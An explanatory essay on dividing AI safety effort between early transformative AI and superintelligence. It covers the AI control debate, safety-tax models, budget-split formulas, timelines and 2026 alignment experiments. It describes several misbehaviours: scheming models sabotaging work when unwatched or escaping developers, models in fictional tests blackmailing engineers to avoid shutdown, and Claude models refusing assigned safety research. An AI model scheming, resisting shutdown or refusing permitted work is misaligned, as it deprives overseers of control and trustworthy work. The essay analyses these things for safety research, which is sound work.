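# Dividing AI safety effort between early transformative AI and superintelligence

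## Two stages of danger and three views of which is worse

Part of AI safety research and policy aims to prevent AI systems from killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. People who take that possibility seriously disagree about when the danger peaks. Some expect that to happen when AI first becomes able to transform the world, at roughly the level of a capable human, while others expect it later, when AI far exceeds humans.

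The disagreement matters because money, staff and political attention are limited, and work that suits human-level systems may do little about the dangers of superhuman ones. A foundation can fund experiments on existing models or theory meant to hold for far stronger ones. A legislator can regulate companies that let AI do their research, or try to stop those companies from building vastly superhuman systems at all.

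*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and *alignment* is the work of making systems pursue the intended ones. A chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned high ratings in training is misaligned in a small way. A misaligned system is *scheming* when it strategically hides the aim it is pursuing, for example by working carefully while people watch and spoiling the work when it expects nobody to check. *Early transformative AI* means the first AI systems that can change the world profoundly, for example by automating much of AI research, but whose quality of thought is still near human level. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

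*Early-stage risk* is the probability that early transformative AI itself causes an irreversible catastrophe. *Late-stage risk* is the probability that superintelligence causes one, given that humanity survived the early stage. The *early-risk view* is that most of the total risk is early-stage, and the *late-risk view* is that most of it is late-stage. If a scheming early system secretly corrupts the research on its successor, and the successor then kills everyone, the case counts as early-stage because the early system caused the catastrophe. If the early system had no hidden aim and its research was simply wrong, the case counts as late-stage.

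As of late 2026, AI agents handle software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March, the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person around 12 hours, though the error bars ran from 5 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has since found that capabilities at Anthropic, which makes Claude, are advancing about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

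### Early systems as helpers that fail

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) uses a picture he admits is somewhat oversimplified, in which only two stages matter, early transformative AI and then superintelligence. In this picture, superintelligence will by default kill or disempower humanity unless somebody first solves a set of hard technical problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. Early transformative AI is far weaker. It matters because many safety researchers hope that people can align these roughly human-level systems well enough to use them, and that the systems will then solve the problems people could not.

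If that is the plan, Wentworth argues, it most probably fails because the early systems do not produce the alignment research it depends on. Their research may look sound but be wrong, and developers cannot check it in the usual way, by building and testing a system, if that system might kill them. In other versions, the company is at fault because its leaders never ask for the research or want it only for appearances, or because a large organisation ends up building a crude simplification of a good answer. None of these failures requires an AI system with a hidden aim. Wentworth says he extrapolates them from how the major AI companies behave now.

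Wentworth notes that many researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 2% to 20% because that is roughly how likely they think it is that an early system schemes successfully. He finds the range sensible for that one event but objects to treating it as the bulk of the risk. Its share depends on how large the late-stage risk is. An early-stage risk of 10% makes up about a ninth of the total if late-stage risk is 90%, and just over half if late-stage risk is also 10%. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his belief that superintelligence is extremely dangerous by default. A reader who doubts that belief can accept everything he says about early systems and still hold the early-risk view.

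Wentworth expects work on early systems to yield few lessons for later ones, which would weaken one argument for doing it. Researchers who study how to contain near-human systems often say they do not expect their methods to carry over to superintelligence, and he thinks most methods would break under much smaller changes. In one thought experiment, progress comes from letting models reason at far greater length, until the record of one system's thinking resembles the written record of a whole society. No human could read a meaningful fraction of it, and summarizing it accurately would be a hard research problem in its own right. The record would probably contain explicit talk of deception, even if the system as a whole were harmless. That talk would reveal little about what the system does, just as a charity's internal discussions of poverty reveal little about whether the charity reduces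 it. The thought experiment illustrates how methods could fail on one possible path, but it doesn't show how often they survive the move from one generation of models to the next.

The two-stage picture also leaves out any systems in between. Wentworth says adding them changes little, because the last generation before superintelligence still has to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The generation before that has to be safe and get its successor to solve that problem, and so on back to the first transformative systems and the people who build them. People therefore have to prevent the first systems from killing anyone and also start the whole process in the right direction. The process can fail at its first step, which is the subject of the best-known reply to Wentworth.

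### The case for stopping early schemers

Buck Shlegeris works on AI control, the field Wentworth's essay criticises. The field studies how to prevent AI systems from doing unacceptable harm even if they are misaligned and try to subvert safety measures. In a reply beneath the essay, Shlegeris calls it a reasonable account of the field's main limitations, but finds it very unconvincing as a reason to give AI control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort.

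Shlegeris argues that the field should have a substantial share, not specifically 20%. He does not derive that figure from anything, and he rejects it as a ceiling.

His reason is that it seems robustly good to prevent scheming early systems from succeeding at extreme subversion, such as escaping from the developer or sabotaging research on a massive scale. The benefit is robust in that it does not depend on a detailed forecast of what comes afterwards, since it is hard to describe a future that goes better because a scheming AI escaped. Shlegeris regards this as close to common sense and thinks the burden of proof lies to some extent with anyone who would ignore the problem. Wentworth also quotes him arguing that scheming is the main plausible way for the first dangerous or extremely useful systems to cause a catastrophe.

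Several of Shlegeris's points narrow his disagreement with Wentworth. He counts getting useful research out of AI systems that scheme against their users as part of AI control, and says that he and his colleagues have mostly studied preventing concentrated catastrophes because that problem is technically simpler. He places getting useful research out of systems that do not scheme, which is closer to Wentworth's worry, outside AI control, though he is keen for people to work on it. He also thinks AI control methods probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems, a phrase he admits is vague. If so, the work is less tied to the early stage than Wentworth's description implies.

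The weak point in Shlegeris's argument is that he gives no quantitative estimate of the field's importance. He says he has never justified one, partly because he finds the case intuitive and partly because an estimate would require forecasting the details of how powerful AI develops. For example, an escaped AI might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise not have built. A failure to contain early systems would then lead to a catastrophe at the late stage, and simply dividing the risk between the two stages would understate the value of early work. Nobody in the exchange tried to estimate how likely this is.

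### What the two left unargued

Wentworth and Shlegeris agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both think early systems could scheme, and both accept that AI control will not make arbitrarily powerful AI safe. Shlegeris says outright that control is not a complete plan and that its researchers do not claim it is. They also agree that it matters a great deal whether people can get trustworthy research from the first transformative systems.

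About eight months after the essay appeared, Wentworth summarized the disagreement in the thread. He expects scheming in early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. They had identified this as the crux but had not debated it. Wentworth thought readers had wrongly assumed it was his turn to answer. In his view, neither man had argued seriously against the other's central belief, which he said was fine because not every debate is worth having.

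Their shorter comments sketch the missing argument. Shlegeris said Wentworth's position seems to require that it does not matter whether huge numbers of AI systems as able as the mathematician John von Neumann are scheming against people, which struck him as crazy. Wentworth replied by listing ways that situation might never arise. The systems that decide the outcome may come before there are huge numbers of such minds. Reading a model's written reasoning may still be enough to catch a schemer at that level. Scheming may not emerge by default, or may fail because the systems do not fully cooperate. Or the future may be so strange that this whole picture is misleading. He thinks these possibilities together are far more likely than the standard scheming story, but he gave no probabilities.

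Shlegeris pointed out that unreliable research is probably much harder to detect and correct if the systems producing it are also scheming, which makes the two problems harder to separate. Wentworth answered that if models stay about as prone to poor work and to scheming as they are now, poor work is by far the bigger obstacle to using them for alignment. Experiments on successive models can check whether that condition holds.

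### A peak between the stages

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies the long-run effects of AI, thinks the greatest danger lies between human-level AI and very strong superintelligence. His argument uses the *safety tax*, the extra investment needed to keep AI of a given capability safe. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) expresses this tax as a ratio. If keeping a technology safe takes $10 million of safety work for every $100 million that developers have put into making it more capable, the tax is 10%. He lets the ratio vary with capability, so one curve can describe very different kinds of problem.

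Problems that people solve once are at one extreme. Builders who know how to make fire-resistant walls can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost, and the curve flattens. Computer security is at the other extreme, because each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack and the defenders never finish. Most technologies mix the two. Cotton-Barratt expects the typical curve to have a hump. A powerless technology needs hardly any protection. A mature one has nothing left to discover, so its users pay only to run safeguards they already understand. In between, people have to pay for both the safeguards and the research to find them. He allows that a technology might have several humps, or none if the safety research happens to finish first.

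A few days later he applied the idea to AI in *AI safety tax dynamics*, on his site *Strange Cities*. He argues that the tax is low at first because systems about as smart as humans have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base, since secretly running their own leading AI laboratory would take enormous computing power and a large organisation. A misaligned system could instead hide in an existing laboratory, use its resources and steer its work, but it would need an overwhelming advantage in information because the laboratory holds the hard power. If something did go wrong, the damage would be less likely to be irreversible.

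Part of this rests on an assumption closer to Shlegeris's view than to Wentworth's. Cotton-Barratt thinks the parasite would have much more trouble surviving if laboratories knew of the possibility and scanned for it, but somebody has to develop and run those scans. Even a low safety tax means some safety work is needed, and skipping work on early systems because his curve is low would remove one of the things that keep it low.

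In Cotton-Barratt's account, the tax peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Such systems could do immense damage if misaligned, and this is also when research is most likely to be automated unevenly. Before that point, AI automates different fields at roughly human speed, so no field gets very far ahead. During it, AI may become superhuman in some fields but not in others. Safety research could in principle pull ahead, but he suspects that capabilities research is easier to automate early, because its success is easier to measure and it depends less on the philosophical judgement needed to recognise which directions are safe.

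METR's recent measurements support the mechanism in this part of the argument. Models keep improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can verify success, but when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The measurements do not show where the peak is, and the newest models are already better at designing evaluations than models from a year ago.

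The tax may fall later, but only if humanity gets through the period when it is highest. Cotton-Barratt expects that by the time strong superintelligence arrives, moderately superintelligent systems will have worked out much of the general theory of aligning minds smarter than oneself, and designers will know how to build minds that think safely by construction and need little oversight. Strong systems could also automate every field about equally well, so whoever allocates the computing power would decide the balance between safety and capability. People would understand the dangers better by then, which would make it easier to agree to put resources into safety. A new way of building AI could make much of the accumulated practice obsolete, though he thinks some of the higher-level lessons would still apply.

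A high tax becomes a high risk only if developers don't do the safety work it requires. Cotton-Barratt thinks the world could manage a peak of 0.1% fairly easily, while a peak at which safety needs a thousand times the investment in capability would take very serious coordination. A sudden rise would be harder to meet than a gradual one. He doesn't estimate how high the peak would be for AI, and he says he is not very confident in the overall picture.

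Cotton-Barratt's peak of danger falls in the late stage as defined here, because it comes after AI has passed human level. But he and Wentworth would prepare for different things, since Wentworth thinks the danger persists at every higher level of capability until somebody has a real solution, while Cotton-Barratt thinks it is concentrated in a band just above human level, where some methods for near-human AI might still work. Cotton-Barratt also says that safety work on early systems should continue, because they bring the first appreciable risk and nobody can go back to deal with it afterwards.

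### Decisions that depend on the answer

The early-risk view gives funders reason to support experiments on models near human level and work on containing them. Wentworth's view gives them reason to support theory that would still hold for superintelligence and better ways to tell whether alignment research done by AI is correct. Cotton-Barratt concludes from his own view that governments and companies should prepare now for agreements to accept a high safety tax later, and that people should speed up the uses of AI that would help with safety research and coordination.

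Legislators face a similar choice between rules for companies whose AI does AI research and limits on building superintelligence at all. An adviser who thinks the early stage is more dangerous will want the first kind of rule in force very soon. An adviser who thinks humanity would probably survive the early stage but probably not the next will value such rules mainly if they provide more time or make a later halt possible.

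Developers have to decide when, if ever, to let AI systems do virtually all further safety work and make the strategic decisions. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends doing so with systems only a little above the minimum capability needed for the job, because control stops being feasible once systems are capable enough. This advice is most appealing to people who expect the danger to climb steeply just past human level. Anyone more worried that the first capable systems will produce research that is plausible but wrong has reason to wait, and to ask what would have to slow down in the meantime.

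## Estimating what extra effort is worth at each stage

Someone who accepts that both stages are dangerous still has to decide where the next million dollars does more good. That depends on how large each risk is, how much the money would reduce it, how much other people will spend on it anyway, and whether work on one stage also helps with the other.

The simplest model treats the stages as two hurdles in a row. Let s₁ be the probability that humanity survives early transformative AI, and s₂ the probability that it survives superintelligence, given that it survived the early stage. Each is one minus the risk at that stage. The probability of surviving both is

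S = s₁ × s₂

Because the two probabilities multiply, preventing an early catastrophe is worth less if superintelligence will probably cause one anyway. Cutting early-stage risk from 10% to 5% would add five percentage points to S if late-stage risk were zero, but only 0.05 points if it were 99%. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues more generally in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that, across a range of models, pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for working to reduce it.

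### A billion dollars at either stage

A commenter who liked the two-stage picture in Wentworth's essay added numbers to it, putting the risk at 10% in the early stage and 99% in the late stage. The commenter assumes that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on, where odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. Spending it on the early stage would then raise the chance of surviving that stage from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to about 95% (18 to 1). Spending it on the late stage would raise the chance from 1% (1 to 99) to about 2% (2 to 99).

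Without extra funding, S is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Spending a billion dollars on the early stage raises S to 0.95%, while spending it on the late stage raises S to 1.8%, a gain 18 times as large.

The reader concludes that both kinds of work deserve billions, even though this result seems to favor Wentworth. The reader is comparing each project with leaving the money unspent. With about eight billion people alive, a twentieth of a percentage point amounts to about four million lives in expectation, at roughly $250 each, not counting future generations. On these numbers, early work is very good value for money, though late work is much better value.

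This is a good reply to anyone who thinks early work is worthless, but it doesn't help a funder who has only one billion dollars, not two. If every further billion also doubled the odds, funders should put nearly ten billion into the late stage, until its risk had also fallen to 10%, before giving early work anything. Later billions will probably achieve less than that, because the first will go to the most promising projects and the best people.

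### A rule for the split

Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that each doubling of the money spent on a stage raises the *log-odds* of surviving it by the same amount. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are convenient because they can rise without limit while the probability stays below 100%.

Let x₁ and x₂ be total spending on the two stages, and let t₁ and t₂ be their tractability, meaning the increase in the log-odds of surviving a stage per unit increase in the logarithm of spending on it. The best split then follows in three steps, where i stands for either stage.

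1. When the log-odds rise by a small amount, sᵢ rises by sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) times that amount, so the logarithm of sᵢ rises by (1 − sᵢ) times that amount.
2. The logarithm of S is the sum of the logarithms of s₁ and s₂. An extra dollar spent on stage i therefore raises it by tᵢ(1 − sᵢ)/xᵢ.
3. At the best split the last dollar does equally well at both stages, because otherwise moving it would help. Setting the two expressions equal gives x₁ : x₂ = t₁(1 − s₁) : t₂(1 − s₂).

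Spending on each stage should be proportional to its tractability times its remaining risk. For example, if the remaining risk is 10% at the early stage and 50% at the late stage (both figures are illustrative), and the two stages are equally tractable, 17% of the money should go to the early stage and 83% to the late stage. If early work is three times as tractable, the split is 37.5% to 62.5%.

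Early work may be more tractable than late work. According to the statement of the AI control agenda that Wentworth quotes in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, companies can contain the first transformatively useful systems without a fundamental research breakthrough. Wentworth says nobody knows how to solve the late-stage problems. If both are right, an extra dollar probably goes further at the early stage, at least until companies have built the known safeguards. If the remaining risk is 10% at the early stage and 90% at the late stage, early work would have to be 2.25 times as tractable as late work to justify the 20% share that Shlegeris mentioned for AI control alone.

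In this rule, remaining risk means the risk left after the money is spent, so a planner has to guess a split, estimate the risks it would leave, and adjust. Spending means the whole world's spending, so a small foundation shouldn't copy the ideal split in its own budget. If the world spends equal amounts on the two stages and the ideal split is 17% early and 83% late, the foundation should give everything to the late stage.

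Dividing money in proportion to each stage's share of all catastrophes would also be wrong. If both risks are 50%, early AI accounts for two thirds of the catastrophes, because half of all possible futures never reach the late stage. But the rule still gives the stages equal amounts, because preventing an early catastrophe only helps in the half of cases where humanity then survives superintelligence.

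### Early work that also helps later

So far the model assumes that work on early systems doesn't help in the late stage. Wentworth's account makes that implausible, because his main complaint about early transformative AI is that it will fail to solve the problems of its successors. Work that prevented this failure would count as work on early systems, but nearly all of its benefit would come in the late stage.

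Let k be the strength of that help, measured as the rise in the late-stage log-odds when the logarithm of early spending rises by one unit. The weight of early work then increases from t₁(1 − s₁) to t₁(1 − s₁) + k(1 − s₂). If k is 0.5 and late work has a tractability of 1, a given percentage increase in early spending helps the late stage half as much as the same percentage increase in late spending. The inputs in the table are again illustrations, not estimates.

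| Remaining early-stage risk | Remaining late-stage risk | Tractability, early : late | k | Early share | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 | 17% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% | 3 : 1 | 0 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 41% | 59% |
| 10% | 90% | 1 : 1 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |

With k at 0.5, raising late-stage risk from 50% to 90% hardly changes the split, because a more dangerous late stage also makes the help from early work more valuable. People who agree on both risks can therefore still recommend very different budgets if they disagree about k. Wentworth would put k close to zero for work on containing near-human systems and much higher for work on checking whether an AI system's alignment research is correct. Shlegeris thinks control methods probably still reduce risk from moderately superintelligent systems, which implies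 a higher k for containment than Wentworth's. Nobody has measured k for either kind of work, and it could be negative for research that mainly makes AI more capable.

Early work may also rescue worlds whose later prospects are worse than average. If a scheming system nearly escapes, that is evidence that alignment is hard or that the developer is careless, and either would also make superintelligence more dangerous. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the late stage on average but only 25% in the worlds that early work rescues. With k at zero, the early share in the table's first row then falls from 17% to 9%. But a near miss might frighten governments into acting, in which case the rescued worlds would do better than average.

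### Where the log-odds assumption fails

The case for diminishing returns of this sort rests on not knowing how hard a problem is. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem that is solved once total effort reaches some threshold, without anyone knowing beforehand even roughly how high it is. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in any tenfold range between a lower and an upper limit, each doubling of total effort between those limits adds the same chance of success.

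For instance, suppose the threshold could lie anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion. That range covers four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points. An extra million dollars adds about a tenth of a point when the field has already spent $100 million, and about a hundredth of a point when it has spent a billion. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends this reasoning from a single problem to a whole field of research.

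This gives equal steps in probability, whereas the split rule assumes equal steps in log-odds. The two are fairly similar when survival is neither very likely nor very unlikely, but even then the difference can change a budget. Under equal steps in probability, and with the same range of uncertainty at both stages, the best spending on each stage is inversely proportional to the probability of surviving it. Remaining risks of 10% at the early stage and 50% at the later one then give a split of 36 to 64, instead of the split rule's 17 to 83. The choice between two plausible curves more than doubles the early share, so the second digit of any of these results is not very reliable.

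Both curves fail when people know something about the size of the job. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task that includes a predictable, repetitive part that takes 1,000 units. Spending less than that achieves nothing, however lucky the researchers are. Some containment work may be like this. A company that monitors half of its AI agents' actions gains little if a scheming agent can do its damage in the other half, and most of the benefit comes as coverage approaches 100%. Where there is a threshold like this, splitting the money between two jobs can leave both unfinished.

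He also considers a problem with a slow method that is sure to work at a cost of 100,000 units, and some chance of a quicker one. Returns look logarithmic for most of the way, then jump when spending reaches 100,000 units. A lasting ban on superintelligence might be a slow but sure fallback of this kind, if governments could enforce it.

A problem may also be impossible to solve in time. If there is a 40% chance of this at the late stage, research cannot raise the chance of survival above 60%, but the log-odds formula allows it to keep rising towards 100%. The rule also uses a single figure for each risk, so a funder torn between the early-risk and late-risk views faces decisions that the rule doesn't cover.

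### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of soon and later

Nearly a decade before his essays on the safety tax, Cotton-Barratt worked on a similar allocation problem in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared safety work for a world in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He called these problems S, for soon, and L, for later.

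In his first model, the value v of a little extra work is the probability p of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. Because the difficulty is unknown, that chance is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the relevant work the problem will receive before people need a solution. It is also proportional to n, which measures how well people can aim their work today. Dividing one value by the other gives

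v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

He collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that people could aim work on the sooner problem somewhat better (a ratio of 1.5), and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. These ratios multiply to about 3.3, so by these estimates extra effort on the sooner problem was about three times as valuable.

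That model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do tomorrow. His second model goes to the other extreme. Each field grows exponentially and feeds on its own past, so anyone who adds 1% to the work done so far leaves the field 1% larger for good. The time available no longer matters, and the comparison depends on h, the work already done on each problem:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

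The median inputs were 0.22 and 3, which give about 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that the two problems deserve similar attention and that work on the later one is useful mainly for attracting more work. He also tentatively concludes that people should pay more attention to AI arriving soon.

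The inputs were very uncertain. Only five people estimated the ratio of future work, and their answers ran from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives about 0.12 using the lowest answer to every question and about 150 using the highest, though no respondent is known to have held either set of views. Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

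### Stages that follow one another

His two scenarios are alternatives, because human-level AI arrives for the first time either soon or later. Early transformative AI and superintelligence come in sequence, and any world that survives the first and keeps developing AI will reach the second. His comparison includes a factor of 0.22 against early arrival because it is unlikely, and no such factor applies to the early stage. But in his model solving the sooner problem saves the world, while getting through the early stage only lets humanity go on to face superintelligence.

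In his first model, this means replacing 0.22 with s₂/s₁. Nobody has checked whether his other medians apply to the two stages. If they do, survival chances of 90% in the early stage and 50% in the late stage give a ratio of 0.56 × 1.5 × 10, or about 8 to 1 in favour of early work. With the 99% late-stage risk from the comment under Wentworth's essay, the ratio falls to about 0.17, or about 6 to 1 in favour of late work.

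That result depends heavily on the factor of 10, which represents the additional work that the later problem will receive. AI systems may now supply most of that work, as in Redwood Research's plan. If people spend the same amount on each stage, the remaining risks are 10% for the early stage and 50% for the late stage, and tractability is equal, then by the split rule the next dollar does five times as much good at the late stage. But if AI systems later add nine times as much late-stage work as people have paid for, the next dollar does twice as much good at the early stage.

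*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* addresses the common claim that most of the safety work that matters will happen at crunch time, so work today matters little. The calculation above adds human and AI work together, so with enough AI labour, earlier human work becomes a tiny share of the total. If the two multiply instead, a good research direction or a reliable way to check results makes all the later labour more productive, and this early work is worth more the more AI labour there is. A human-written batch of experiments that an agent could repeat in an afternoon probably only adds to the total, while a correct account of what the experiments should test probably has a multiplying effect.

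The amount of later AI labour could also be modest. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who imagines one year in which AI makes safety work three times as fast and another in which it makes it ten times as fast. He halves the benefit to account for delays and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular, which leaves about six extra years' worth of progress. He calls this quite optimistic. If the field would otherwise have managed four more years of work, six extra years would multiply the total by 2.5, far less than Cotton-Barratt's factor of 10. The same piece suggests postponing engineering-heavy projects until agents can carry out detailed plans for them, while starting early on the systems that will let agents do safety research.

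None of this is a reason to delay safety work. Some people go further and argue for reaching the final stretch sooner, so that the most relevant safety work can begin. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* responds that this amounts to having every alignment researcher stop work for some years and then resume. Working through those years and continuing afterwards is strictly better.

### Which work to do early

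The value of a year's work also depends on when somebody does it. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one reason to wait and four to hurry. The reason to wait is nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years on a distant threat may find that the real threat was a different one, that the approach was wrong, or that ordinary AI research would have done the work anyway.

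Work that changes a field's direction is worth more early, since a mistaken course wastes more effort the longer it lasts. Training that makes people or organisations permanently better is also worth more early. The same is true of recruitment, because an hour of recruiting now could plausibly yield a hundred hours of work later. Ord's last reason for starting early is what he calls serial depth, meaning that some research has to go through stages in order, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. He is least sure about this reason and notes that the examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most.

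Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that steering or growing the field could have ten times as much. But he was writing when surveyed experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Now that systems near human level are already in use, nearsightedness is hardly a reason against studying the early stage. It is still a reason against detailed engineering for superintelligences whose design nobody knows. It is less of a problem for theory meant to hold for any design, which is probably where serial depth matters if it matters anywhere.

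### The leverage of short timelines

Many people now argue that AI safety work should concentrate on *short timelines*, meaning futures in which transformative AI arrives within a few years. They say these futures are more neglected, because governments and other funders will have had less time to respond, and more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. It is also easier to plan for companies and methods that already exist. These arguments are about when AI arrives, not which stage is worse, but people often use them to support early-stage work because there is so little time left to do it.

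Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, disputes that conclusion. The note compares how much a given effort could achieve if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. Longer timelines give people who worry about AI takeover more years to recruit, invest and learn what works. Progress after AI research is automated would probably also be slower, leaving institutions more time to respond. AI that arrives soon will probably come from current methods. Because those methods begin with training on human writing, they may produce systems that are unusually easy to align, which is a reason to doubt that short timelines are riskier.

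Their less familiar objection is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better. A world that avoids AI takeover may still end up under a tiny group of rulers, or commit to permanent values too hastily. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of avoiding such outcomes and found the future about 30% to 50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if in 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

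Those percentages deserve little weight. The two researchers' estimates of how good the future would be in the 2027 world differ by a factor of about four or five, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines ahead. The structure of the argument does hold up. It is the same two-stage product as before, with the quality of the future in place of s₂.

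Forethought recommends focusing people's work and money on different timelines. Researchers and policy specialists who can start now probably have the most influence over takeover risk on short timelines, when skilled people are scarcer than money. It recommends that funders focus on timelines closer to 2035, because new projects could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A longer period with controllable human-level AI would also let funders hire as many AI systems to do research as they can pay for.

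The earlier argument that AI labour will far exceed today's work on superintelligence depends on having enough time to use that labour. If AI research speeds up suddenly, there may be very little time to use controlled human-level systems before superintelligence arrives. The late stage would then receive less AI labour than in optimistic plans, and human work done beforehand would matter more. Expecting AI to arrive soon is therefore a weaker reason to neglect late-stage work than it first appears.

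In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival. He suspects that AI safety specialists already prepare for it heavily, and may have moved from insuring against it to betting on it. He thinks they probably undervalue projects that need five or more years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of it coming too late. The greater neglect of urgent work now can matter more than this 20% loss, but he guesses that a project needing five to ten years would still be someone's best option about half the time.

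Two people with the same forecast may have good reason to focus on different timelines. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI developers and in key government posts focus on very short timelines, and that high-school students focus on longer ones.

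## Choosing experiments on models near human level

People who hold the early-risk view expect the dangerous systems to resemble the ones companies already run. If they are right, researchers can produce many of the failures they fear in existing models, measure how often they happen, change something and measure again. This is *empirical safety research*. Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he expects to see many of the problems behind misalignment in advance. He thinks being able to study and iterate on them helps a lot in building safeguards that work.

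People who hold the late-risk view have less reason to fund experiments on today's models, because those experiments help with superintelligence only as far as their findings carry over. This carryover is part of what k represents in the rule for splitting a budget. Several results from 2026 bear on how large k is.

### Kinds of experiment

A *capability evaluation* gives a model tasks and counts how many it completes. A company can use the result to decide how to release the model. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It therefore limited the release to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues recount in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

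A *propensity evaluation* measures how often a model misbehaves when given the opportunity. A company can use the result to decide whether to trust the model with its own code or research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested four leading models as coding assistants inside a fictional AI company. They found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but two Claude models often refused to do the work. A company that wants AI to help with safety research needs to know about refusals as well as sabotage.

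Shah thinks capability and propensity evaluations need different timetables. Capabilities improve fairly smoothly, so a company can test them every so often and leave a safety margin. Propensities can shift between one model and the next because of small changes late in training, so a company that relies on a model's good behaviour has to test that model. He also points out that a misaligned model can probably do more harm inside the company, where it has more permissions, than outside, so a test just before public release comes too late to prevent that harm.

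Some researchers train models to have a known fault, such as a hidden aim. These models are called *model organisms*, after the animals used in laboratories. The researchers measure how often a detection method finds the fault, or whether further training removes it. The results help developers choose methods for models whose faults are unknown.

The weakness of this approach is that a planted fault may differ from one that arises by itself. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a similar problem in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. Current models don't pursue coherent hidden goals across situations, so his team trains against covert actions as an easier stand-in for the scheming it expects later.

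*Interpretability* researchers study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. They look for patterns that correspond to something meaningful, such as detecting signs of a test, then strengthen or weaken a pattern and measure how the model's behaviour changes. This could help a developer determine whether a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

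Such experiments need careful controls. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a machine-written news summary, an AISI team repeated one of Anthropic's experiments on GLM-5, a Chinese model. Altering patterns in the model unrelated to testing, such as one about where books are placed, changed the rate of blackmail in a test as much as altering the patterns for recognising a test. If the summary is accurate, a change in behaviour after researchers alter a pattern is poor evidence that they found the right one.

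### Changing how a model learns to behave

In experiments on alignment training, researchers change the training data and measure whether a known failure becomes rarer. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and a remedy in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the blackmail occurred mainly because nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while in the scenarios the model acted as an agent with tools.

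The main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, in which the assistant always behaved well, only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

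The researchers then tried data that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Using 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of this data matched the best result, which had used about 85 million.

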